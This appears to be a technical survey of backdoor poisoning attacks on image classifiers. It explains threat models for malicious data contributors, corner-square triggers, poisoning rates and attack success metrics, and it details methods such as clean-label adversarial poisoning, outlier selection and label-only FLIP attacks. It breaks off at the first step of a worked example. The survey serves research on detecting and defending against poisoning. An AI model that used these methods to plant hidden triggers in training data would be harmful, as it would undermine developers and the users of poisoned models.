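# Backdoor poisoning by malicious data contributors: the threat model, the corner-square trigger, and attacks with one or many target labels

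## Pooled training data and what a backdoor is

In a backdoor poisoning attack, someone who supplies part of a machine-learning system's training data alters some of the examples they contribute. The system trained on this data handles ordinary inputs about as well as it would have without the attack, but it gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2017, on image classifiers.

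An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, in the form of a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and returns one label from a fixed list: "stop sign", say, or the digit 7. In a neural network the picture passes through layers of arithmetic, and the result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The developer collects labelled examples, each of them a picture x together with the label y that the classifier ought to return for it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit. Write f for the classifier and θ for its weights. Training on N examples looks for weights that make the average error small:

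L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label. The algorithm takes a handful of examples, finds a small change in the weights that would lower their loss, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Every example counts for 1/N of the average, whoever supplied it, and the formula does not depend on whether a label is true.

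A low average error on the training data is weak evidence that a network has learned anything general, because a network with enough weights can memorize its examples. Developers therefore hold back a test set of pictures that are not used in training and count how many the classifier gets right. iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of plants and animals, does this for the classifier that suggests species names. *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species*, a 2024 iNaturalist announcement, reports an average accuracy of 90.7%, estimated from 1,000 random observations in each group of organisms, none of them seen in training. In May 2026, iNaturalist (2026) announced an update with over 1,300 new taxa.

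A held-out test measures performance only on the kinds of pictures in the test set. If none of those pictures carries the trigger, a high score does not show what the classifier does when the trigger appears.

### Where the examples come from

Few developers take and label all their own pictures. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) note in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that some popular public datasets, including ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, rely on volunteers or on material fetched from the internet. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) observe in *Clean-Image Backdoor* that model owners normally hand labelling to outside firms because it is laborious. They add that deliberate false labels are hard to tell from honest mistakes, and cite a finding that 30% of one Google dataset on emotions had severe labelling errors.

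Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) shows the mixture of sources behind Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026 that accepts images as well as text. European Union rules require developers of general-purpose AI models to publish such a summary by the day a model goes on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Claude Opus 5's training data included more than a billion images, from sources including public datasets, commercially licensed data, private datasets from other third parties, pages gathered by the company's own web crawler, and synthetic data. Text came from these sources too, and from users who allowed the company to train on their chats. According to the model's system card, crowd workers engaged through data work platforms also compare and test its outputs. Anthropic depends on outside suppliers much as the developer of a classifier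 does, although Claude Opus 5 has no fixed list of labels.

Outsiders cannot trace much of this data. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation of the summary, found that the summary described no individual dataset besides Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developer presumably knows more, but perhaps not enough to vet all the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models that AI development relies on. The report also says that hidden triggers had not yet been found in attacks outside the laboratory. The evidence on backdoors is therefore almost entirely experimental.

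### Two conditions and a stamp

A backdoored classifier meets two conditions. Let x be a picture with true label y, let τ(x) be the same picture with the trigger added, and let c be the target label, the class that the attacker wants:

- on clean inputs, f(x) = y;
- on triggered inputs, f(τ(x)) = c.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines the attack in essentially this way, as one that pursues both goals at once. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A classifier that always answers c meets the condition on triggered inputs but is useless, and any good classifier without a backdoor meets the condition on clean inputs. In practice, both conditions hold only for most pictures, and the standard for clean inputs is relative. Gao and colleagues ask that the backdoored network perform no perceptibly worse than a clean counterpart, so even a mediocre classifier can have a highly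 effective backdoor.

For images, τ is usually a stamp. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the common formula, which with t for the pattern reads

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

The mask m is a grid of the same size as the picture, with values between 0 and 1, and it determines where the pattern t replaces the original. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Take a grey picture of nine pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and stamp one white pixel in the bottom-right corner:

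```
   image x           mask m        pattern t       result x′
0.2  0.5  0.1        0  0  0        0  0  0      0.2  0.5  0.1
0.4  0.9  0.3        0  0  0        0  0  0      0.4  0.9  0.3
0.0  0.6  0.2        0  0  1        0  0  1      0.0  0.6  1.0
```

The mask is 0 in the top-left pixel, so the result is (1 − 0) × 0.2 + 0 × 0 = 0.2, the original value. The mask is 1 in the bottom-right pixel, so the result is (1 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1. A mask value of 0.5 there would give 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, a half-transparent mark. Many experiments apply the same operation to a few more pixels to make a small white square in a corner.

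Before training, the attacker stamps some of the examples they supply. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker also gives these examples the false label c, from clean-label poisoning, in which they keep their true label. The developer then trains as usual, and the average error falls fastest if the network learns the link between stamp and label along with everything else. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker or anyone else who knows the trigger can stamp a new picture to make the classifier output c.

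### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoning rate

Suppose a developer trains a ten-class classifier on 50,000 pictures, and an attacker has stamped and relabelled 500 of them. The test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each class.

The poisoning rate is the number of altered examples divided by the size of the whole training set: 500 / 50,000 = 1%. The choice of base matters. If the attacker supplied only 2,000 of the pictures, a quarter of that contribution is false although the rate for the pool is 1%. (Some attacks add examples instead of replacing them. With 500 extra pictures the rate would be 500 / 50,500, or 0.99%.)

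Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without the trigger that the classifier gets right. If it gets 9,200 of 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 92%. This figure is informative mainly when compared with the clean accuracy of the same classifier trained without the poison.

To measure the attack success rate, the tester stamps the trigger on test pictures and counts how many receive the target label, leaving out the 1,000 pictures that already belong to the target class. If 8,730 of the remaining 9,000 receive the target label, the success rate is 8,730 / 9,000 = 97%.

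The success rate leaves out pictures from the target class because even a clean classifier gives most of them the target label. Suppose a clean classifier, also with 92% accuracy, ignores the stamp completely. It returns the target label for 920 of the 1,000 pictures in that class and, by ordinary error, for perhaps 80 of the other 9,000. Counting all the pictures would give it a success rate of 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%, even though it has no backdoor. With only two equally common classes, the rate would be about 50%. Leaving out the target class lowers the 10% to 80 / 9,000, or 0.9%, which is the baseline for judging a weak attack.

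Papers differ on whether to exclude the target class from this measure. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) excludes it, but the definitions in Gao and colleagues and in *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, do not. The difference is slight for strong attacks. In the invented example, if 990 of the 1,000 stamped target-class pictures kept their label, including them would give 97.2% instead of 97%. The two figures can differ considerably when an attack succeeds one time in ten, or when a defence has nearly removed a backdoor.

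### What separates a backdoor from other attacks

Some poisoning attacks degrade a model on inputs of every kind until it is no longer usable, rather than planting a hidden rule. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A simple form is label flipping, in which the attacker gives some pictures wrong labels without changing the pictures themselves.

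Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping with a backdoor attack. One of their datasets was MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits. They used 8,000 of these for training and 2,000 for testing. For label flipping, they gave a random share of the training images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they took an equal share of the training images, all showing digits other than 0, stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of each, and labelled them 0. They trained two linear models (logistic regression and a support vector machine) and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, but no neural networks. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the results on MNIST were as follows; the success rate excludes images of the digit 0.

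| Model | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100.00% |

Out of 2,000 answers, logistic regression got 141 fewer correct with label flipping and five fewer with the backdoor. A developer who watched only test accuracy would probably notice the flipped labels and miss the backdoor, which worked on nearly every stamped image. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoor still succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on MNIST.

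The contrast is less clear in the other rows. Label flipping reduced the random forest's correct answers by only 15, so even crude poisoning does not always lower accuracy noticeably. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the backdoor lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points at the 20% rate. These are single runs with one random seed, so differences of a few images could be chance, but the seven-point gap for logistic regression is too large for that.

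NIST also lists targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to get a few particular inputs wrong, such as one photograph. Overall accuracy may barely change, as with a backdoor, but the attacker has no trigger to add to a new picture.

Adversarial examples need no access to training. The attacker takes a trained classifier and computes a change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The change usually works for only one picture, and the attacker has to compute a new one for the next. Some changes, called universal patches, work on many pictures and so closely resemble triggers. Gao and colleagues explain that the attacker has to find such a patch among the weaknesses a given model happens to have, but can choose any mark as a trigger, because the model is trained to respond to it. According to NIST, backdoors are the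 only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

But the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In the US programme, Reese and colleagues had research teams examine thousands of trained models and decide which contained a backdoor. False alarms were a major problem, because a patch that reliably caused a wrong answer might be a planted trigger, an adversarial patch or just a sign of poor training. The organisers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that the planted triggers would stand out. They also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model picks up from honest data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit these as well. In the strict sense, then, a rule counts as a backdoor partly because somebody put it there on purpose.

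### Two meanings of "multi-label"

The simplest backdoor has one target label. An attacker can also plant several backdoors, so that the model classifies a digit with a mark in the top-left corner as a 3 and a digit with a mark in the top-right corner as an 8. Gao and colleagues list this variant as "multiple triggers to multiple labels" and note that few studies up to 2020 had considered it. From here on, "multi-label attack" means an attack with several target labels, although each picture still has only one true label. The success rate is stricter for these attacks because a picture with the top-left mark counts as a success only if the model classifies it as a 3, not as another target label such as 8.

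In the wider machine-learning literature, "multi-label" more often describes a task in which the classifier should report every object in an image, such as a bus, a pedestrian and a handbag in a street photograph. In 2023, Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers of this kind by falsifying only the annotations. They chose photographs that already contained a particular combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, so that the combination became the trigger.

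## The attacker as data contributor: the threat model from 2017 to 2025

A threat model is an account of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Two papers introduced backdoors in neural networks in 2017, and they assumed very different attackers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a dishonest firm that trains the network on a customer's behalf. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, imagined someone who slips a few pictures into the training data and has no other contact with the system. (They are not the group that wrote *Clean-Image Backdoor*.)

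### The dishonest trainer

Training a large network could take weeks of computing in 2017, and many developers paid a cloud service to do it. In the model of Gu and colleagues, the user fixes the shape of the network (how many layers it has and how large each one is), sends this description to the trainer and gets back the weights θ′. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they keep a private set of pictures, D_valid, and accept the network only if its accuracy A on this set reaches some minimum a*:

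A(f_θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*

The trainer cannot change the network's architecture or see the private images, but may do anything else, including adding false examples to the training set, changing settings such as the learning rate, or setting the weights by hand.

In a second scenario, the user downloads a trained network and retrains part of it for a new task. Here Gu and colleagues did edit weights directly, which an attacker who only contributes data cannot do. In a backdoored classifier for US traffic signs, they found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After retraining on Swedish signs, the network's accuracy on signs carrying the trigger was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the edit.

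Gu and colleagues mostly planted their backdoors by poisoning the training set, though. *BadNets* does not quite show that a data supplier could have done the same, because some of the experiments with handwritten digits required changes to the step size and the number of examples per step to get training to converge. A supplier controls neither setting.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) closed this gap in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks, using a standard network and an unmodified training procedure. Stamping and mislabelling about 75 pictures, 0.15% of the training set, was enough to create a very effective backdoor.

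### A few dozen pictures among 600,000

The attacker in Chen and colleagues has no control over training and knows neither the network nor any of the clean examples. They add n false examples to N clean ones, with n far smaller than N. The paper's motivating case is an office door that opens by face recognition. Someone on the team that collects the photographs, or an intruder in its systems, adds a few pictures so that the system will later identify the attacker as a colleague with wider access.

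To test this, Chen and colleagues used a public collection of faces cut from YouTube videos. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 pictures, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They then split the images into separate sets for training, making poison and testing, so that the simulated attacker never saw a training picture. The attacker still had an advantage that a real outsider might lack, because the poison images came from the same collection as the training and test images and had been cropped and aligned the same way.

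The simplest attack by Chen and colleagues uses a whole photograph as the trigger. The attacker picks one face, makes five copies with slight random noise in every pixel, and labels all five as another person. Chen and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on data that included these copies, then tested it with the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In all ten repetitions, the network assigned the target label to every one of these test images. Its test accuracy was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison.

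The other attacks use a pattern that can go on any face. In some, the attacker stamps a picture of glasses over the eyes. In others they blend a pattern k into the entire photograph x:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · k

This is the stamping formula with the mask set to α at every pixel. The attacker can use a small α to keep the pattern faint in the training pictures, which a person might inspect, and a larger α later to trigger the backdoor.

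| Trigger | Pictures added | Share of 600,000 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, slightly varied | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% | 97.50–97.85% |
| Glasses, medium size | 57 | 0.01% | about 90% | 97.50–98.00% |
| Random pattern, α = 0.2 in training, 0.5 in use | 115 | 0.02% | 97.43% | 97.82% |
| Cartoon cat, α = 0.02 in training, 0.2 in use | 115 | 0.02% | 83.00% | 97.26% |
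| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training | 57 | 0.01% | 7.25% | 97.50–98.00% |

The backdoor planted with five pictures works only on near-copies of one photograph, much like the targeted poisoning that NIST lists separately. A trigger that works on other people's faces took 57 pictures. That is a tiny share of the collection's 600,000, but the collection averages about 470 pictures per person, so 57 extra ones would make up roughly a tenth of everything labelled as the target. Checking each person's pictures separately might therefore reveal poisoning that a check on the whole collection would miss.

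The last row of the table shows how much the attack's success depends on the trigger. With 57 pictures, faint purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time, while faint black frames nearly always failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses give the network more to learn from because they cover more of the face. With 577 pictures, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

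They also tried the attack with real glasses, and it worked, but much less dependably than the digital version. They photographed five friends wearing the glasses, from five angles each. Digitally stamped poison was not enough here, so the attacker had to include real photographs as well. For each friend in turn, they added the 20 photographs of the other four to the training set, together with up to 180 digitally stamped pictures, and tested on that friend. With sunglasses, the attack succeeded on all five photographs of two people after 40 poisoned pictures, but it did not do so for the other three even after 200. With reading glasses and 80 poisoned pictures, it succeeded on at least one photograph of each person.

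Three simple defences did not help much. Counting pictures per person shows little when the counts are already uneven. Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poison in the two attacks they checked. Finally, they took a face-recognition network that others had trained on clean data and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. The single-photograph attack still needed five pictures. The stamped sunglasses now needed 230 to reach 93%, but a random blended pattern needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

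### Poisoning without a trigger

Before *BadNets*, *AUROR*, a December 2016 paper by Shen, Tople and Saxena, had studied attacks by contributors to shared training. In its setting, each user trains on their own data, sends only masked weight updates to a central server, and cannot see anyone else's examples. *BadNets* calls this the closest earlier work. According to *BadNets*, the attack poisons 10% of the data and gets a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time, but a validation set would expose it.

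The original results are more varied. Shen and colleagues divided MNIST, the digit dataset, among 30 users with 2,000 pictures each. A malicious user took all their pictures of one digit, copied them until they filled their share, and labelled them as another digit. With three malicious users out of 30, the attack worked 65% of the time on average across all pairs of digits. The 99% is the best case, and passing off a 4 as a 0 worked only 3% of the time. The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points, from 86% without an attack.

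On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, the same share of malicious users lowered accuracy by only 2 points. A developer could overlook that drop, but the two attacks tried on this dataset succeeded only 31% and 26% of the time. Checking each class separately would still reveal the attack, because it affects ordinary pictures of one kind of sign rather than only pictures containing a trigger.

### The contributor model written out

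Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, put the contributor at the centre of the threat model. J contributors each supply a set of labelled examples, the sets do not overlap, and the developer merges them:

D = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_J

The attacker, contributor k, submits an altered set D_k′ in place of D_k, and the developer trains as usual on D_k′ and everyone else's unaltered sets. If D_k′ is the same size as D_k, the poisoning rate cannot exceed |D_k| / |D|. For example, someone who supplies 2,000 of 50,000 pictures can poison at most 4% of the data. The insider in Chen and colleagues fits this scheme as a contributor who supplies only the n false examples.

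In its strict form the model amounts to the following.

- The attacker wants a backdoor that gives the developer no reason to reject the classifier.
- They know what the task is and what is in their own examples. They do not know the network, the training settings or the other contributions.
- They can change pictures, labels or both, anywhere in D_k.
- They cannot edit other people's examples, influence how training runs or touch the weights. They also cannot test the finished classifier before the developer releases it.
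- Later, they or an accomplice must be able to present a triggered input.

The last requirement rules out many triggers that work well in digital images. If the classifier accepts uploaded files, an attacker can edit every pixel. If it takes its pictures from a camera at a door or on a car, the trigger has to be something in the scene, such as glasses or a sticker on a sign, and still work when the angle and light change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that blending a pattern into the whole image may not be feasible in a real attack, so they introduced the glasses.

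### When someone checks the labels

A dirty-label contributor submits pictures of dogs and trucks labelled "bird", and anyone who looks at them can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues showed that a developer could find some poisoned examples by checking only a few hundred pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to find the pictures that fitted their labels worst in a training set of 50,000. About 20 of the set's 100 poisoned examples were among the 300 worst.

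The attack mostly fails if the attacker stamps only pictures that really show birds. With a quarter of the target class (1,250 pictures) stamped, its success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognize a bird by its shape and feathers, so linking the stamp to the label does little to reduce the training error.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to recognize before stamping them. Their more effective method uses adversarial examples in an unusual place, the training set. The attacker trains a network of their own and looks for a small change to each picture that raises this network's loss ℓ as far as possible:

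x_adv = the x′ that maximizes ℓ(f_θ(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. The attacker stamps the altered picture and leaves its true label in place. The usual features are unreliable in these pictures, so the stamp is easier for the network to learn. With 75 such pictures (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on clean pictures did not visibly change unless the attacker stamped the entire class. In that case, the network relied on the stamp so heavily that it misclassified clean pictures of the class.

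These figures come from training without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training pictures. Augmentation made a stamp in one corner almost useless, but it strengthened the attack when the attacker copied the stamp into all four corners. With a fainter stamp in four corners, the attacker needed at least 300 pictures.

This contributor controls less than Chen's insider but knows more. Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training procedure and has data like the developer's. They call this realistic because most developers use the same standard architectures and public datasets exist for most purposes. They also tested an attacker who prepared the pictures with a different type of network trained on a different dataset. That attack was weaker but clearly more effective than stamping unaltered pictures.

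### A supplier of one class

In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) restricted both the attacker's control and the attacker's knowledge. The attacker supplies all the pictures of a single class and sees nothing else. Examples would be a botanist who sends in photographs of a plant that grows only in their region, or an employee who provides their own photographs for a face-recognition system. The labels stay correct, and the target label is the class the attacker supplies.

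Their attacker leaves the pictures unaltered apart from the trigger, but chooses carefully which ones to stamp. They run each picture through a publicly available network that someone else has trained, and take the list of numbers this network computes as a description of the picture. The distance d between two pictures depends on the angle between their descriptions. Each picture x then gets a score, its average distance to the k most similar pictures in the class (they used k = 50):

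s(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, xᵢ)

A high score means a picture is unusual, such as one of a bird taken from a strange angle. The attacker stamps the trigger on the highest-scoring pictures, for much the same reason that Turner and colleagues distorted theirs.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the attacker added the patch from *BadNets* to 500 images, which made up 10% of the target class and 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded 45% of the time when the attacker chose these images at random, and about 92% of the time when the attacker chose unusual ones. With only 250 images, choosing unusual ones raised the success rate from 31% to as much as 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 94%.

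The method was much less effective on German traffic signs. With the same patch on 10% of the class, the success rate rose from 5.8% to at most 10.9%, barely a working backdoor. A trigger made of faint wavy stripes reached 48% when the images were chosen at random and 57% when unusual images were chosen. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked only one class in each dataset. Turner and colleagues had found large differences between classes, so the strong CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect which class Nguyen and colleagues chose.

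### An annotator who never touches a picture

An outside annotator controls only the labels and so cannot add a trigger to the training images. *Clean-Image Backdoor* instead used objects already in the photographs as the trigger. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted a backdoor whose trigger appears in no training image.

Their method, FLIP, searches in three steps for false labels that push the weights in the same direction as stamped pictures would.

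1. The attacker trains backdoored networks of their own on pictures that they have stamped and mislabelled, and saves the weights at many points along the way.
2. From a saved point θ, they take one training step on a batch that includes stamped pictures and arrive at weights θ_poison. Starting again from θ, they take one step on the clean versions of the same pictures with adjustable labels, and arrive at θ_label. They adjust the labels to shrink the gap between the two results, ‖θ_poison − θ_label‖² / ‖θ_poison − θ‖², and repeat this from many saved points. The labels in this step are sets of probabilities, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
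3. A real annotator must give one label per picture. The attacker therefore picks the m pictures for which the adjusted label most strongly favours a wrong class, and gives them that class.

On CIFAR-10, a trigger of wavy stripes succeeded 99.4% of the time with 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, a larger loss than in most of the attacks above. A patch in all four corners succeeded 95.3% of the time with 300 false labels. A trigger of three altered pixels succeeded only 29.9% of the time, even with 1,500 false labels.

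The main results make two assumptions that favor the attacker: the attacker knows the training pictures and the network, and the trigger has to work on only one source class, such as trucks. Jha and colleagues relaxed both. The attack was weaker when it had to work on pictures of every class. False labels designed for one network still worked 98% of the time on a related network when the attacker used 1,500 of them, but only 40% of the time when the developer retrained the last layer of a large pretrained network of a very different type.

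The attackers described so far compare as follows. "Own" means the attacker's own contribution.

| Work | Pictures | Labels | Training | Knowledge of other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | any | any | full control, except the network's shape | whole training set |
| Shen and colleagues | own | own | own local part only | none |
| Chen and colleagues | own | own | none | none |
| Turner and colleagues | own, small changes | must look correct | none, but knows the procedure | has similar data |
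| Nguyen and colleagues | own, one class | stay correct | none | none |
| Jha and colleagues | none | some | none, but knows the network in the main tests | sees the pictures |
| Dawson and colleagues | own | own | none | none |

### Realistic attackers and worst cases

Dawson and colleagues argue that much of the field has studied the wrong attacker. They write that few developers outsource their training, and that a training company that planted backdoors would ruin its reputation. If an outsider could tamper with a developer's own training process, that would already be a catastrophic security failure. They also dismiss triggers that cover the whole image, because a camera cannot add such a precise pattern to everything it sees. An attacker who contributes to a shared database does not need control over training or a trigger that covers the whole image.

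Gu and colleagues cite Amazon's prices as evidence that cloud training was popular. The hourly price of a large machine hit its ceiling of $144 two days before a major conference deadline in 2017. But customers who rent a machine usually run their own training program on it, so high demand for machines is weak evidence of how many people hand over the training itself.

The argument is weaker for downloaded networks. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive when a user retrains a network for a new task, and a stranger who uploads a network under a false name has no reputation to lose. Dawson and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues as an example of whole-image triggers, which is a little unfair because Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses on real people.

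Their own experiments give the attacker realistic access but a generous amount of data. They split each dataset among five contributors. One to three of these were malicious, and each malicious contributor supplied 10% of the data, stamped every picture and gave all of them one target label. An ordinary network trained on the pool with one such contributor classified 99.0% of clean MNIST digits correctly, but only 9.8% of stamped ones, about the share that belonged to the target class anyway. With three attackers, each with a different trigger and target label, all three backdoors worked in the same network. This supports the view that contributors need no help from inside the training process. Still, a contributor whose 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures all carry a bright patch and the same label would be easy to catch by hand, and Chen's insider with 57 pictures would be much harder. (The defence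 that Dawson and colleagues built on knowing who supplied what comes up in a later section.)

It also makes sense to assume the worst when testing a defence, because a developer rarely knows what an attacker has found out, and standard architectures and public datasets are easy to guess. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less, provided that the weaker attacker has no options the stronger one lacked. When testing whether an attack is possible, it is more informative to assume a weaker attacker. If Chen's insider succeeds, anyone with more power could do at least as well, but a contributor may not be able to repeat an attack that relied on control of training.

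### Choosing from the whole training set

Many papers describe their attacker as only poisoning data but give that attacker much more access than a contributor has. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) describes a commonly used threat model in which the attacker can access the clean training set and modify a proportion of it, and lists several well-known attacks that assume this. The attacker does not control training, but can look through everyone's examples and pick the most useful ones to alter.

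This fits the real situation in which someone downloads a public dataset, poisons part of it and uploads the result for others to use. The attacker then supplies the entire training set, and J is 1. It does not fit a pool with many contributors, and the difference can be large, as *Wicked Oddities* shows with the jump from 45% to 92% from choosing examples within a single class. According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier methods for choosing examples first had to train a stand-in network on the full labelled training set. A contributor who sees only D_k cannot do that.

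Some work has begun to measure how much the restriction hinders the attacker. *Confidence-driven Sampling* includes a test in which the attacker can poison only examples from a particular subset. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) assumes that the victim collects data from several sources, and distinguishes between attackers who hold only some of the examples, those who hold only some of the classes, and those who hold only some of the domains (for instance, photographs but no drawings).

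The annotator in Jha and colleagues, who cannot change any pixels, is one of the best-informed attackers by this measure. They need to see the pictures to choose which 1,000 labels to falsify. The attack weakened as the annotator saw a smaller random part of the training set, and it was more sensitive to this than to a wrong guess about the network. An annotation firm that labels the whole dataset would see all of it, but a single crowd worker might see only a few hundred pictures.

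## The white square in the corner: the standard single-label attack, 2017 to 2026

The simplest backdoor attack a contributor can make uses one mark and one false label. Researchers often test this attack with a small white square in the bottom-right corner of the image and call it "BadNets", after the 2017 paper. But none of the five triggers in that paper was a white square, unless a single bright pixel counts as one.

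### Where the square came from

Gu and colleagues used two triggers for handwritten digits, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. For road signs they used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign.

The plain white square appeared by 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors to test the detection method they present in *Neural Cleanse*. They put the square at the bottom right of pictures from four collections. It measured 4 × 4 pixels on MNIST digits and German traffic signs, 5 × 5 on faces from YouTube, and 24 × 24 on larger portraits. They describe this as roughly 1% of the picture, although on the digits it is 16 of 784 pixels, or 2%. *Neural Cleanse* also illustrates BadNets with a white square at the bottom right, which may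 be why later authors remember that attack that way. An earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also tested, had already put a square in the same corner, but it covered 7% of the picture and had a pattern computed to excite particular neurons.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, also used a square at the bottom right, and cited Wang and colleagues for it. From then on, descriptions of the original attack differed. Turner and colleagues describe its trigger as a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, show it as a white square always in the top-left corner. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, also say that BadNets used a white square, but not where it was placed.

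Reimplementations of the attack also differ in the trigger they use. The "BadNets" trigger is a black and grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), a 4 × 4 square of random pixel values in *SCALE-UP* (2023), and a 3 × 3 checkerboard at the bottom right in *PSBD* (2024). The white square spread to other attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) puts one in each of the four corners for a clean-label attack.

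Two success rates for "BadNets" may therefore refer to different marks. This probably matters little when the attack works almost every time, and more when little of the data is poisoned or a defence has weakened the backdoor. One 2023 study varied the square deliberately. It is also titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security), but it is separate from the study of defences mentioned earlier. It used squares with sides 4%, 6% and 8% as long as the picture's, in five positions and three colours. The colours were black, white and a randomly picked green, included so that the results would not depend only on extreme pixel values.

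### Why researchers chose a corner

Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom-right corner was dark in every digit image without a trigger, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident and the network had nothing else to learn from brightness in that spot. Wang and colleagues justify their square by noting that it does not cover the face or the sign, and that its shape and colour do not occur naturally in the pictures. The second reason is weaker for photographs in general, because a white square in the corner may be hard to tell from a bright sky.

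The square is also very easy to reproduce, because the attacker sets a few pixels to their maximum value and does not have to train a network or design a pattern. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software library with 20 attacks and 32 defences, includes BadNets as a classic baseline and leaves out methods that were hard to implement or reproduce.

But an attacker using a realistic trigger would face several difficulties that the corner square avoids. A physical sticker has to go on the object, where it covers something. In the road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, a yellow square lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, and from 88.3% to 72.6% on speed-limit signs. Some errors on pictures with a sticker are therefore caused by the sticker itself rather than by poisoning.

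Another difficulty is that the developer may crop the training pictures at random. *Rethinking the Trigger* crops each picture before stamping it, so the square is always complete and in the same place. A contributor, however, has to stamp the pictures before the developer crops them. The paper's cropping procedure adds a four-pixel border around a 32 × 32 picture and then cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. A 3 × 3 square already in the corner would be complete in only 25 of the 81 possible windows and missing from 32 of them. With false labels, though, cropping may weaken the attack less than it weakened the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, because a mislabelled picture gives the network no other reason to choose the target label.

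Testing a defence against the square can also make it look better than it is. Wu and colleagues found that most defences easily removed BadNets, but Chen and colleagues' attack, which blends a faint pattern into the whole picture, resisted most of them on all four datasets.

### The experiment step by step

In this example, a training set has 50,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. One contributor supplied 1,000 of them, 100 per class.

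1. The contributor chooses a target label, say "bird".
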